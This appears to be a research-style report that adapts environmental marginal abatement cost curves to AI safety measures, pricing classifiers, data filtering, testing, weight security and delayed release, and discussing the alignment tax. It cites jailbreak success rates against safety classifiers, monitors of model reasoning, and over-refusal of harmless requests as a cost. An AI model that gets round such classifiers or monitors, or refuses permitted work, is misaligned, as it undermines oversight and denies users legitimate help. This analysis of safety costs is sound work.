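# Estimating the marginal cost of AI safety measures across developers

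## Abatement cost curves and the kinds of cost in AI safety

A marginal abatement cost curve is a graph that ranks ways of reducing a harm by the cost of each further unit of reduction, from cheapest to most expensive. Climate planners use these curves to compare measures such as building insulation and wind power by the cost of each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. AI developers face a similar choice when they try to make a model less dangerous. They can filter the training data, screen user requests, test for longer or hold the model back, and each measure uses computing power or staff time, loses customers or causes delays. Nobody appears to have published a cost curve that covers several AI developers, but some of the material for one exists in engineering papers, company disclosures and regulators' estimates.

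Abatement is how much a measure reduces a harm below the level it would otherwise reach. Marginal cost here is the extra cost of one more unit of abatement, and it usually rises as abatement increases because people tend to fix the easy problems first. Measuring either requires a baseline, which *Setting the Foundation* (2024), a chapter of the economic guidelines of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defines as the best estimate of how the world would develop without the new regulation. The chapter warns that the choice of baseline can profoundly change the results. For an AI developer, the baseline is whatever the company would have done without the measure. If a law requires a safety test that one company already runs and a rival has never run, it adds almost no cost or abatement at the first company but the full cost and abatement at the rival.

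### Reading a stepped curve

Most published curves look like a staircase of boxes, one for each measure. Clean Air Task Force's *Understanding a Marginal Abatement Cost Curve* (2026), a fact sheet on methane, explains how to build one. The width of each box is the baseline emissions multiplied by the fraction that the measure would remove. The height is the measure's net cost over its lifetime divided by the emissions removed. The boxes are arranged side by side, with the cheapest on the left.

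A hypothetical gas field would leak 1,000 tonnes of methane. On the cost curve, a repair programme that stops 40% of the leak is a box 400 tonnes wide. If the programme costs $200,000 more than it earns, the box is $500 a tonne high. If the operator can sell the captured gas for more than the repairs cost, the box extends below the horizontal axis, and the repairs are a negative-cost measure. Climateworks Centre's *How to read a marginal abatement cost curve* notes that the lower such a box extends, the greater the saving.

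A reader starts at the left and moves right until the combined width of the boxes reaches the abatement wanted. The height of the last box is the marginal cost, and the combined area of the boxes up to that point is the total cost. Each height is the average cost per unit of abatement for a whole measure, so the staircase only approximates a smooth curve. The widths do not always add up, since one measure can change how much is left for the next to remove.

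### Why differences between firms matter

Suppose two firms must together abate 8 units of some harm. Firm A's marginal cost starts at zero and rises by 10 with each unit it abates, so it is 10 after one unit and 20 after two. Firm B's also starts at zero but rises by 30 a unit. Each firm's total cost is the area under its marginal cost line, which is 5q² for A and 15q² for B, where q is the number of units that firm abates.

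| | A abates | B abates | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4 | 4 | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Equal marginal cost | 6 | 2 | 180 | 60 | 240 |

Under the equal split, marginal cost is 40 for A and 120 for B, so shifting a little of the work from B to A saves money. Further shifts stop saving money when A abates 6 units and B abates 2, because both firms then have a marginal cost of 60. Total cost is then a quarter lower than under the equal split, for the same amount of harm abated.

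Firm A would object to this arrangement because its bill has more than doubled. Letting the firms trade can resolve the objection. If each firm owes 4 units and A sells its 2 surplus units to B for 60 each, A pays 60 net instead of the 80 it would pay under the equal split, and B pays 180 instead of 240. EPA's *Regulatory and Non-Regulatory Approaches to Environmental Policy* (2024) describes the same mechanism for pollution permits, in which firms trade until their marginal costs are equal.

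The savings from equalizing marginal costs across firms depend on how much the firms' costs differ. In a problem from *Exercise notes 3*, two industries with marginal costs of 30 + 3q and 30 + 6q, where q is the amount abated, must abate 20 units between them. An equal split costs 1,050, while equalizing marginal costs reduces the total to 1,000, a saving of under 5%. When firms have similar costs, a uniform rule does little harm, and there is no need to estimate a separate cost curve for each firm.

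### What AI developers can do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour with examples and feedback. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the product.

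Safety measures attach to different points in this sequence.

| Safety measure | What the developer does | Where the cost mainly falls |
|---|---|---|
| Safer training | Trains the model on human ratings, or on sample attacks, so that it declines harmful requests | Possible loss of skill; staff time |
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material before training | Sifting huge datasets; useful text removed by mistake |
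| Classifiers and monitors | Runs a separate model that judges requests and answers, or watches the main model's reasoning | Extra computing at inference; refusal of harmless requests |
| Testing | Measures dangerous abilities and pays experts to attack the model | Staff time; delay |
| Weight security | Guards the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft | Staff and equipment; slower internal work |
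| Delayed or restricted release | Waits, admits only some users, or cancels the launch | Lost revenue and lost time |

Release decisions are already part of written company policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks set out how a company will manage risks as its models improve. The framework of Naver, a South Korean company, provides for opening a risky system only to authorised users or withholding it until further safety measures are in place. Meta's framework, as summarised in the same report, rules out release at a "high" level of risk and stops development at a "critical" one.

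### Five kinds of cost

Compute is the easiest cost to see. A classifier that reads every conversation needs its own chips, and engineers express this cost as compute overhead, the extra compute as a percentage of what the unprotected system uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a 23% overhead for the first such system for Claude, Anthropic's model, which was high enough to limit the system's use in practice.

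A safety measure can add a lot of latency, the time a user waits, even when it uses little compute. For example, an AI agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf, might have to wait for a person's approval before making a payment. The approval uses almost no compute, but it may take minutes. A chat service with millions of users could not work this way.

A safety measure has a capability cost when it makes the model worse at something. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the example of InstructGPT in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. When OpenAI trained this early model on human feedback, its scores fell on some standard tests of translation and question answering. Mixing some of the original training data back in reversed most of the drop. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is also a capability cost because the model fails at a task it could have done.

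Staff time goes into designing measures, labelling data and trying to break the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its system, roughly a working year for one person.

Safety work can also delay deployment. Leike recalls that turning a raw GPT-3 into a model aligned well enough to deploy took about nine months. Around the time ChatGPT appeared, his team could do the same work in three months because it could reuse code and data. He did not expect this improvement to carry over automatically, because more capable models would at some point need new techniques, which would lengthen the delay again.

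Some of these costs are fixed and others variable, which is one way AI developers come to resemble firms A and B. The hours spent attacking a classifier are a fixed cost because they do not depend on how many customers the model later has, while the classifier's compute is a variable cost that grows with every request. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and that a model ten times smaller would have needed a similar effort. If that smaller model had cost a tenth as much to build, the same work would have come to 50–200% of its budget. A 23% compute overhead, by contrast, is proportionally the same for a large company and a small one.

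Published figures are enough to draw a crude box for an AI curve. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. With a 23% compute overhead, the box is 81.6 percentage points wide and about 0.28% of compute per point high. The unit is less reliable than a tonne of methane, which is the same whoever emits it, because there is no known way to convert a percentage point of blocked test attacks into real-world harm prevented. The box also leaves out the other four kinds of cost, which would need a common scale before they could be added.

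### The alignment tax

Researchers often refer to all these costs together as the alignment tax, or safety tax. This is the extra cost of a safer AI system over an equally useful one built without the safety work, and it can take the form of money, time or lost performance. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with making it popular.

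At one extreme, the alignment tax is zero. The safe system is as good as the unsafe one and costs no more, so no developer has a reason to ship the unsafe one. At the other extreme, the tax is so high that safety work would destroy everything useful about the system or cost more than anyone could pay, which leaves a choice between an unsafe system and none.

For a tax between those extremes, the reference entry *Alignment tax*, citing a 2020 talk by Christiano, gives two options: get developers to pay it, or reduce it. On a cost curve, the first means moving further to the right and the second means lowering the boxes. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* draws nearly the same distinction, between a developer's "safety budget" and its safety technology. It also cautions against predicting behaviour from costs alone, because a company under pressure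 from regulators, staff or the public may choose whatever satisfies them, even if another measure would improve safety more for the same money.

Machine-learning papers often use the term "alignment tax" more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that drops from 70 to 67 has an alignment tax of 3 points. This is easy to measure, but it excludes staff costs, delay and the cost of running classifiers.

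The choice of baseline matters as much here as in pollution control. Leike reports that human raters preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, so this kind of training had a strongly negative tax compared with a raw pre-trained model. The content restrictions may well have a positive tax compared with the same InstructGPT without them, because the model refuses some legitimate users. It therefore seems a mistake to write the loss into the definition, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) does when it says that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. That wording rules out negative-cost measures in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, takes a better approach and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

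### Cheap or expensive?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how high the tax is. Some hold that good safety measures are nearly free, or soon will be, and Anthropic's classifiers are strong evidence for this view. The company's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second version adds about 1% to compute. It uses less compute than the first version because a probe, a very small classifier that reads activity the main model has already computed, checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

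*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* applies similar reasoning to far more expensive measures. If only one action in a thousand could lead to catastrophe, a developer can spend a hundred times the normal amount on that action and raise its total costs by only about 10%. The usual objection to expensive measures, that a cheaper rival will undercut any company that pays for them, assumes that the company pays on every action its AI takes.

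The argument works only if someone can identify the dangerous actions in advance. Also, 10% is not obviously small. Leike thought a performance tax of that size might become prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he grants that the products differed in other ways. He would tolerate a much higher tax outside the market. If AI systems did alignment research that would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 11% of that budget.

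Others think the most important measures are expensive. Yudkowsky titled a 2017 essay "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", where AGI means an AI with general abilities like a person's. A Redwood Research post describes a range of measures, from ordinary safety measures at the cheap end to a decision not to train or deploy a model at the expensive end. As an example of what a measure might cost, it gives a 20% slowdown of all the developer's computing and labour. Its author used to focus on cheap techniques that a few people inside a company could implement, but now leans more towards pressing companies for larger sacrifices.

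Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a law that splits the tax into two parts, one that shrinks towards zero as models grow and one that stays fixed because it depends on the structure of the data. If the law holds for real systems, larger models will reduce the tax but not necessarily eliminate it.

Much of the disagreement may come from looking at opposite ends of the same cost curve. Climate policy has had a similar disagreement. The World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023) argues that a country that wants to cut emissions by 10% should take the cheap options and skip the expensive ones, but that a country aiming for almost zero cannot ignore the hard cases. Cheap options can even misdirect the second country's efforts, because a slightly better petrol engine costs little per tonne saved but does not help produce a car without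 emissions. In AI safety, a classifier with a 1% overhead may be most of what a developer needs to stop casual misuse of a chatbot. But a developer that wants the chance of catastrophe close to zero also has to count the cost of slowing the whole company by a fifth, or of never selling a model it has finished.

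## How environmental cost curves are estimated and where they have failed

Environmental economists estimate abatement cost curves in three main ways: they list the available measures and estimate the cost of each, run a model of the economy under rising carbon prices, or infer costs from what firms have spent. Governments and consultants have used these curves since about 1990, so critics have had time to find the faults and researchers have had time to check some of the forecasts. Anyone estimating a curve for AI safety measures faces the same choices with much less data.

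### Listing measures one by one

The best-known lists come from the consulting firm McKinsey. Its 2007 global curve, presented in McKinsey Quarterly's *A cost curve for greenhouse gas reduction*, started from a baseline of emissions without new policy, using projections from the International Energy Agency and the EPA. The analysts then listed measures in power, manufacturing, transport, buildings, forestry, and agriculture and waste. For each measure, they estimated the extra cost over the technology it would replace. For wind power, for example, they divided the extra cost over cheaper fossil-fuel electricity by the emissions avoided. They also estimated how many tonnes of emissions each measure could feasibly remove by 2030.

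This method requires equipment prices, fuel prices, a discount rate for comparing present and future money, and an assumption about how widely each technology will spread. Much of this input is judgement, and the results can depend heavily on it. McKinsey found 26.7 billion tonnes of possible abatement a year at €40 a tonne or less. Keeping greenhouse gases to 450 parts per million of the atmosphere, a common target at the time, required 26 billion. The annual cost would be about €500 billion, or 0.6% of the world's projected output in 2030, but it could reach €1,100 billion if more expensive measures were needed.

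The measures costing under €40 a tonne would cut emissions by 26.7 billion tonnes, only slightly more than the target of 26 billion. Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at the power station and buries it, accounts for 3.1 billion tonnes of that total. McKinsey's analysts assumed that its cost would fall to €20–30 a tonne and that 85% of coal plants built after 2020 would use it. If a quarter of those 3.1 billion tonnes is not achieved, the measures under €40 miss the target. The analysts called such assumptions "clearly debatable", and almost none of the coal plants built since 2020 capture their carbon.

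### Running a model of the economy

A modeller can simulate a whole economy instead of using the list. *Marginal Abatement Costs and Marginal Welfare Costs for Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* (Morris, Paltsev and Reilly, 2011) studies curves of this kind, which relate the tonnes abated to the price of emitting carbon dioxide.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes in a model with no carbon price. The modeller runs the model again with a price of $20 a tonne, and emissions drop to 90 million. At $40 they drop to 84 million. Firms in the model keep cutting until the next tonne would cost them more than the price, so the price in each run is the marginal cost. The marginal cost is therefore $20 after 10 million tonnes of abatement and $40 after 16 million.

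The model needs national accounts, which record what each industry buys from the others, along with energy data and estimates of how readily firms and households switch to alternatives. It captures knock-on effects that a list of measures leaves out, such as a fall in the price of coal when people burn less of it. The output is a smooth line with no named measures on it, so a government can't use it to choose what to build. The line also moves when conditions change elsewhere. *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) cites several modelling studies, including one by Morris and colleagues, in which a country's abatement costs depend on energy prices or climate policy abroad.

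### Inferring costs from what firms did

To estimate cost curves statistically, researchers collect each plant's output, fuel prices, wages, emissions and total cost over several years, then fit an equation that predicts total cost from the other figures. If C is the predicted cost and e is emissions, the marginal cost of abatement is −∂C/∂e, the rise in cost when emissions fall by one unit and everything else stays the same. For example, if a plant would emit 50 tonnes without controls and its cost in dollars is C = 1,000 + 2(50 − e)², its marginal cost is 4(50 − e), which is $40 a tonne when it emits 40 tonnes and $80 a tonne when it emits 30.

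Firms' accounts include expenses that engineers forget, but only for levels of abatement that firms have tried. Few firms have records of abatement close to 100%, where unit costs are typically highest according to *Technology and learning in a global MAC curve* (2015). Also, if the plants that cut their emissions are the ones that could do so cheaply, their costs understate what other plants would pay.

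| Method | Data it needs | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of measures | Prices, performance and expected spread of each technology | A staircase of named measures | Relies on expert judgement; misses some costs |
| Economic model | National accounts, energy data, estimates of switching | A smooth curve for a country or region | No named measures; moves with outside conditions |
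| Statistics from firms | Costs, prices and emissions of many plants over time | A cost equation for each type of plant | Covers only what firms have already tried |

### Hidden costs and unclaimed savings

Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, list many faults in the curves and advise policymakers to treat them as one tool among several. Many of the faults come from estimating the cost of each measure separately. Curves built this way include what insulation costs to buy and install, but not the days a family spends finding a builder and clearing out the loft, so they can understate the cost. They can also overstate the net cost, because they leave out side benefits such as cleaner air.

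Negative-cost measures have caused the most argument. McKinsey put about 6 billion tonnes a year, almost a quarter of its total, at zero or negative cost, mainly in buildings and transport. If these measures save money, it is strange that people have not already adopted them. Brookings' *More on negative costs of reducing greenhouse gases* calls it peculiar to assume negative costs at all. Wagner, in *What counts as climate mitigation costs*, accepts that institutional barriers are real but sees them as problems for policy to overcome, and thinks McKinsey was right to point to the potential.

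Some measures that appear to save money may go unused because of a barrier, and others because the curve omits some of their costs. For example, a landlord has little reason to pay for insulation if the tenant gets the lower bill. A building standard can fix that, but it can't recover the days a family loses while builders work in its home. Estimates should include time and disruption in a measure's cost, and report separately what it would take to remove a barrier.

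### Overlapping measures and moving baselines

Measures also change each other's effects. A house uses 100 units of gas. Insulation alone would cut this by 30% and a new boiler alone by 20%, but together they would save 44 units rather than 50, because the boiler saves 20% of the 70 units left after insulation. If the boiler costs $200, its cost per unit saved rises from $10 to about $14 once the insulation is in. Sometimes measures reinforce each other instead. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte point out that electric cars and clean electricity save more together than the sum of what each saves alone.

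One fix is to recalculate each measure with the others in place. *A marginal abatement cost curve for material efficiency accounting for uncertainty* does this for steel in the UK, with four measures running in parallel, including reused beams and smaller cars. Together they could cut steel demand and the associated emissions by about 12%. PE Media Network reported, in an article on a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, that curves that account for the wider energy system are becoming more common.

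A wrong baseline distorts cost estimates even when the measures are independent. In the methane example from the previous section, a $200,000 repair programme removed 40% of a 1,000-tonne leak, at $500 a tonne. If the field would have leaked only 600 tonnes without the repairs, the same programme removes 240 tonnes and costs $833 a tonne.

McKinsey published the second version of its global cost curve in January 2009, having built it in 2008 during a period of steady growth. The financial crisis then changed the outlook for the economy and for emissions, so Enkvist, Dinkel and Lin had to update the curve, mainly to reflect the new baseline. Kesicki and Ekins add that a list of measures can use inconsistent baselines or count the same tonne of abatement twice. A curve is easier to trust if its makers publish the baseline and redraw the curve under at least one plausible alternative.

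### Why the cheapest measure may not come first

Readers of a step-shaped cost curve may conclude that they should use up the cheapest option before starting the next. The National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), a workshop summary, warns that such curves give the illusion that every option is equally likely to happen and faces no limits on how fast it can spread.

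Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte use invented numbers to show what can go wrong. An economy emits 5 billion tonnes a year and has two measures available. "Cheap" costs $30 a tonne and can remove 1.5 billion tonnes a year, but takes 25 years to reach that level. "Deep" costs $60 a tonne and can remove 3.5 billion tonnes a year, but takes 70 years. The goal is to cut annual emissions by 75%, or 3.75 billion tonnes, by 2050.

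The cheap measure can supply at most 1.5 billion tonnes of the cut, which leaves 2.25 billion for the more expensive deep measure. The deep measure can expand by only 50 million tonnes a year, so it needs 45 years to reach that amount and has to start in 2006. The cheap measure can wait until 2026, so the planner should start the deep measure 20 years earlier.

An interim target can make a later target impossible to meet. A planner who aims only for a 15% cut by 2020 faces a discounted cost of $28 billion up to that date, compared with $112 billion for one who also plans for 2050, because the first planner relies on the cheap measure. But if the deep measure starts only in 2021, it reaches 1.5 billion tonnes by 2050 and the two measures together reach 3 billion, which is too little to meet the 2050 target no matter how much the planner spends.

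This reversal depends on how the government sets its target. When Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte limit total emissions over the whole period instead of emissions in 2050, starting the deep option before the cheap one is never optimal. The two still overlap in their main example, where the deep option begins in 2023, four years before the cheap one reaches its full potential. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) also favour significant early investment in a later and more general treatment, *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*.

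McKinsey's curves account for speed by estimating what each technology could achieve by a certain date, but the width of each box combines speed with potential. A reader cannot tell whether a narrow box represents a measure with little potential or a large one that has barely started. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte recommend reporting cost, full potential and speed as separate numbers.

### Uncertainty that never reaches the graph

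Cost curves draw each measure as a box with sharp edges, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. If one measure costs between $5 and $35 a tonne and another between $15 and $45, a chart of the midpoints shows the first as cheaper, at $20 against $30, although the second could easily be the cheaper one. McKinsey's article gives an average of around €20 a tonne for wind power and mentions in the text that the range is wide, depending on the site and on how much weather-dependent power the grid already has. The standard solution is to show ranges for both cost and potential. The UK steel curve includes data on cost uncertainty, and Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte point to a similar practice in the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel.

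### How negative costs upset the ranking

Even with perfect data, ranking by cost per unit puts measures that save money in the wrong order. Suppose measures X and Y each save $100, but X abates 10 units of harm and Y abates 100. X then costs −$10 per unit and Y costs −$1. A standard curve places X to the left of Y, as the better option, even though Y saves the same amount of money and abates ten times as much harm.

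The error comes from dividing cost by abatement. For a measure that costs money, more abatement lowers the ratio, as it should. But when a measure saves money, the ratio is negative, and more abatement moves it up towards zero, which makes the measure look worse. *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures* (Taylor, 2012) illustrates this with two identical houses, one with gas heating and the other with electric. If both fuels cost the same, insulation saves £15.41 per megawatt-hour of heat in either house. It avoids 51.8 kg of carbon per megawatt-hour in the gas house and 124.1 kg in the electric one. The cost per tonne is therefore −£297 for gas and −£124 for electricity, so the curve ranks the gas house first even though insulation avoids less carbon there. A third house with almost carbon-free heating would rank above both.

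A bad ranking of money-saving measures matters only when an owner has to choose among them. An owner who can afford them all should take them all, in any order. But budgets and staff are usually limited, and a bad ranking then wastes them.

Taylor looks for a better formula and proves that none can meet two reasonable conditions. A larger saving or more abatement should always improve a measure's score, and an investor and an environmentalist should never have grounds to dispute a ranking. The second condition requires a score that depends only on the ratio of cost to abatement, but any such score violates the first condition when costs are negative. Multiplying the saving by the abatement ranks X and Y correctly, with scores of 1,000 and 10,000, but it can also give the same score to a measure that saves a lot and abates little and one that does the opposite. The investor and the environmentalist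 would each break that tie differently.

Another option is to price each unit of abatement and add its value to the saving. Suppose measure Z saves $150 and abates 40 units. At $1 a unit, Y is worth $200 and Z $190, but at 50 cents the ranking reverses, with Y worth $150 and Z $170. Taylor rejects this approach because people would not agree on the price. This objection seems too strict for a government that has already adopted an official carbon price, but it is serious where no such price exists.

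Taylor proposes ranking measures in tiers. One measure beats another if it is better on either saving or abatement and no worse on the other. Y and Z both beat X, but neither beats the other, so they share the top tier and X goes below them. This method leaves some measures tied, but it avoids rankings that the two criteria don't support.

The effect on rankings varies. Taylor reapplied the method to a set of British measures, and only three changed places, largely because most of them saved electricity and so avoided the same emissions per unit of energy. The effect was worse in McKinsey's 2007 curve for the UK, which ranked building improvements, at about −€140 a tonne, ahead of better lighting, at about −€115, even though Taylor estimates that lighting saves more money per megawatt-hour (roughly €62 against €51) and also avoids more emissions.

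### Forecasts and outcomes

Two well-known studies compare predicted costs or savings with what happened, and the errors run in opposite directions.

In 1990 the United States created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Power companies met their limits for much less than early estimates had suggested. Carlson, Burtraw, Cropper and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, investigated whether trading explained the difference. They estimated marginal abatement costs statistically from the records of coal-burning plants and used them to compare the cost of the permit market with that of a uniform emission standard.

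For plants that switched to low-sulphur coal, marginal costs had fallen by more than half since 1985, because the technology improved and the coal became cheaper. The freedom to take advantage of these changes saved more than trading itself. In the long run, trading could save $700–800 million a year compared with the uniform standard, but firms missed most of the possible gains in the first two years. The two-firm example in the previous section assumed that firms find every profitable trade from the start.

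Home insulation saved less energy than predicted. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, studied a US programme that insulates and repairs low-income families' homes for free. From a sample of about 30,000 Michigan households, they chose some at random and encouraged them to apply, with home visits, phone calls and help with the paperwork. About 6% of the encouraged households took part, compared with less than 1% of the rest. Because the encouragement was random, the difference in energy use between the groups can be used to estimate the effect of the work on households that joined because they were encouraged.

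The programme's engineering model had predicted more than three times the savings that households achieved, and the work cost about twice as much as the energy it saved. For every $100 spent, the model predicted more than $150 in lower bills, but households saved about $50. A cost curve based on the model would therefore have shown the work below the axis, as a net saving, when it belonged above the axis, as a net cost. Households do not seem to have used their savings to keep their homes warmer, since the researchers found no significant rise in indoor temperature. Low take-up of the free service also suggests that paperwork and disruption are real burdens, though this was one programme in one state.

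*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared advance estimates of the direct costs of environmental and workplace safety rules with later assessments. In the working-paper version, the estimate of total cost was too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for 6, which supports the common suspicion that regulators exaggerate costs. However, much of the error came from the amount of abatement. Some rules cut less pollution than expected, so they cost less in total but also did less good. For example, if a rule removes 60 tonnes of pollution instead of the predicted 100, at the predicted $10 a tonne, its total cost is 40% below the estimate even though the estimated cost per tonne was correct.

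Rules from the EPA and the US workplace safety agency cost more per unit of abatement than estimated about as often as they cost less. But rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, had consistently lower unit costs than predicted. Harrington and colleagues attribute errors in the estimated quantity of abatement to uncertain baselines and incomplete compliance, and name unexpected innovation as an important reason unit costs were overestimated.

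Later reviews found similar problems with benefits. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, the research group Resources for the Future reviewed a set of environmental rules and found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 by at least 25%, and underestimated 6. No single correction factor would fix such errors, because halving every cost estimate would have given a figure that was about right for sulphur but even further off for insulation. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), drawing partly on the EPA's reappraisal of its rule on mercury pollution, argues that rules should leave firms free to choose how they comply, which tends to lower costs and copes better with surprises. An escape hatch can help if costs turn out far higher than expected.

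### Checks for a new curve

A curve for AI safety measures would be open to every one of these errors. Before relying on one, a reader could check the following:

- The baseline is explicit, and the curve appears under at least one alternative. A classifier looks far more useful next to a raw model than next to one that has already learned to refuse dangerous requests.
- The abatement figure for each measure allows for the others. If two classifiers catch mostly the same attacks, the second adds a full computing bill and very little safety.
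- Costs include staff time, disruption and lost users, and come from records of actual use where such records exist.
- Cost, potential and lead time appear as separate numbers. If a security programme takes three years, a developer cannot wait to start it until a model is worth stealing.
- Ranges accompany the estimates, and the order of the measures survives when the estimates move within them.
- For any measure that saves money, the saving and the abatement appear side by side, without a ratio.
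- Someone goes back later to compare both the cost and the abatement with the forecast. Developers have an advantage here over a government that insulates houses, because they can switch a safeguard on for a random share of requests and measure the difference within days.

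## Putting compute, latency, capability and safety on common scales

To draw a cost curve, a developer must express all costs in one unit and all safety gains in another. Costs can be measured in money or compute, though some are hard to convert. Safety gains are harder to put on a common scale because they have no standard unit comparable to a tonne of carbon.

### Turning lost performance into compute

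Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the costs of alignment into a performance tax (lost capability), a development tax (staff, compute and human ratings) and a time-to-deployment tax (delay).

Lost performance usually appears as a lower test score, which can't be added directly to spending on chips. Leike therefore converts the loss into the extra inference compute needed to recover the performance. If the unaligned model scores Z on some task, and the aligned model needs T% more compute to reach Z, the alignment tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to reach Z, it uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%.

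Leike's next example overstates the tax. For a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, he multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%, which includes the one answer per task the model would have written anyway. Over 100 tasks, the model writes 90 single answers and 10 sets of four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100, so the tax is 30%. In general, best-of-n on a share p of tasks adds p(n − 1), plus whatever the scoring program uses.

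The formula also holds only if enough extra attempts always recover the loss. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this condition fails when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose an unaligned model writes correct programs 90% of the time and the aligned version 80%, on tasks of equal difficulty. Automatic tests pass every correct program but also half of the wrong ones. Of 100 programs from the aligned model, 80 are correct and pass, 10 are wrong and pass, and 10 fail. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, the result is correct 80 times out of 90, or 88.9%. This takes about 11% more compute than a single attempt, and further attempts cannot raise accuracy to the unaligned model's 90%.

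On two sets of coding problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the basic tests but failed a fuller set. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized these false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They compared strong and weak models rather than safe and unsafe versions of the same model, but the same arithmetic applies. The gain from extra compute also varies, and *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) treats the gain from best-of-n as something to forecast separately for each model and set-up. A performance tax expressed in compute therefore means little unless the task and the checker are specified.

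Training compute is another possible unit. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then calculated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to perform as poorly on medical articles as the filtered model. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was less than one seven-thousandth of the compute they had used, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The same calculation can measure side effects, such as any slowdown in biology, which they wanted to keep. A curve of intended effects against side effects could then use compute on both axes. But the unit measures what a model has learned, and a 7,000-fold slowdown in weapons chemistry would not necessarily mean 7,000 times less harm.

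### Pricing latency, refusals, staff and delay

Latency has a market price because some developers sell speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for $16 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $80 per million output tokens, double the standard prices of $8 and $40 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If a safety check lengthens a 10-second answer to 25 seconds, a customer could roughly restore the original speed by paying double. The delay is therefore equivalent to a price increase of at most 100%, and less for customers who would rather wait.

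This price is unstable. When Anthropic launched fast mode in February 2026 on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, Willison (2026) recorded a price six times the normal one, which would have made the same delay a 500% tax. The price of speed also depends on the job. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and standard speed for long tasks that run unattended. Finout, which sells software for managing cloud bills, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at half price for customers who accept slower processing, and a few more seconds of checking would cost those customers almost nothing. Fast mode also can't shorten the wait for a person to approve an action.

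Over-refusals can be measured in money but not in compute, because if a model always refuses a harmless question about household poisons, more attempts won't produce an answer. Suppose a service earns two cents on each of a million daily requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of them. It loses $100 a day in revenue from those requests. If one in a hundred of the refused users also cancels a $20 monthly subscription, each day's refusals cost another $1,000 for every month those users would have stayed. This second loss is harder to measure because people cancel for many reasons. A softer response than refusal reduces both losses. Finout reports that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it at half the price, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

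Staff time can be converted to dollars using pay. At an assumed $150 an hour, the 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers would cost $255,000. That figure is too low if the company cannot hire more people with the same skills, because the true cost is then the value of the work they would otherwise have done. If a researcher could have made a $500 million training run 1% cheaper, having them work on safety instead costs the company $5 million. Staff hours also don't measure the whole burden. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the complexity of implementing a technique as part of its safety tax, alongside lost capability.

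Estimating the cost of safety also requires deciding which models to charge for shared research. Leike suggests that the whole field's effort could count towards the development tax on AGI. But he would not charge today's models for the search for a solution that works at any scale, since they don't need one. Two companies with identical spending could report very different development taxes if they allocate shared research differently.

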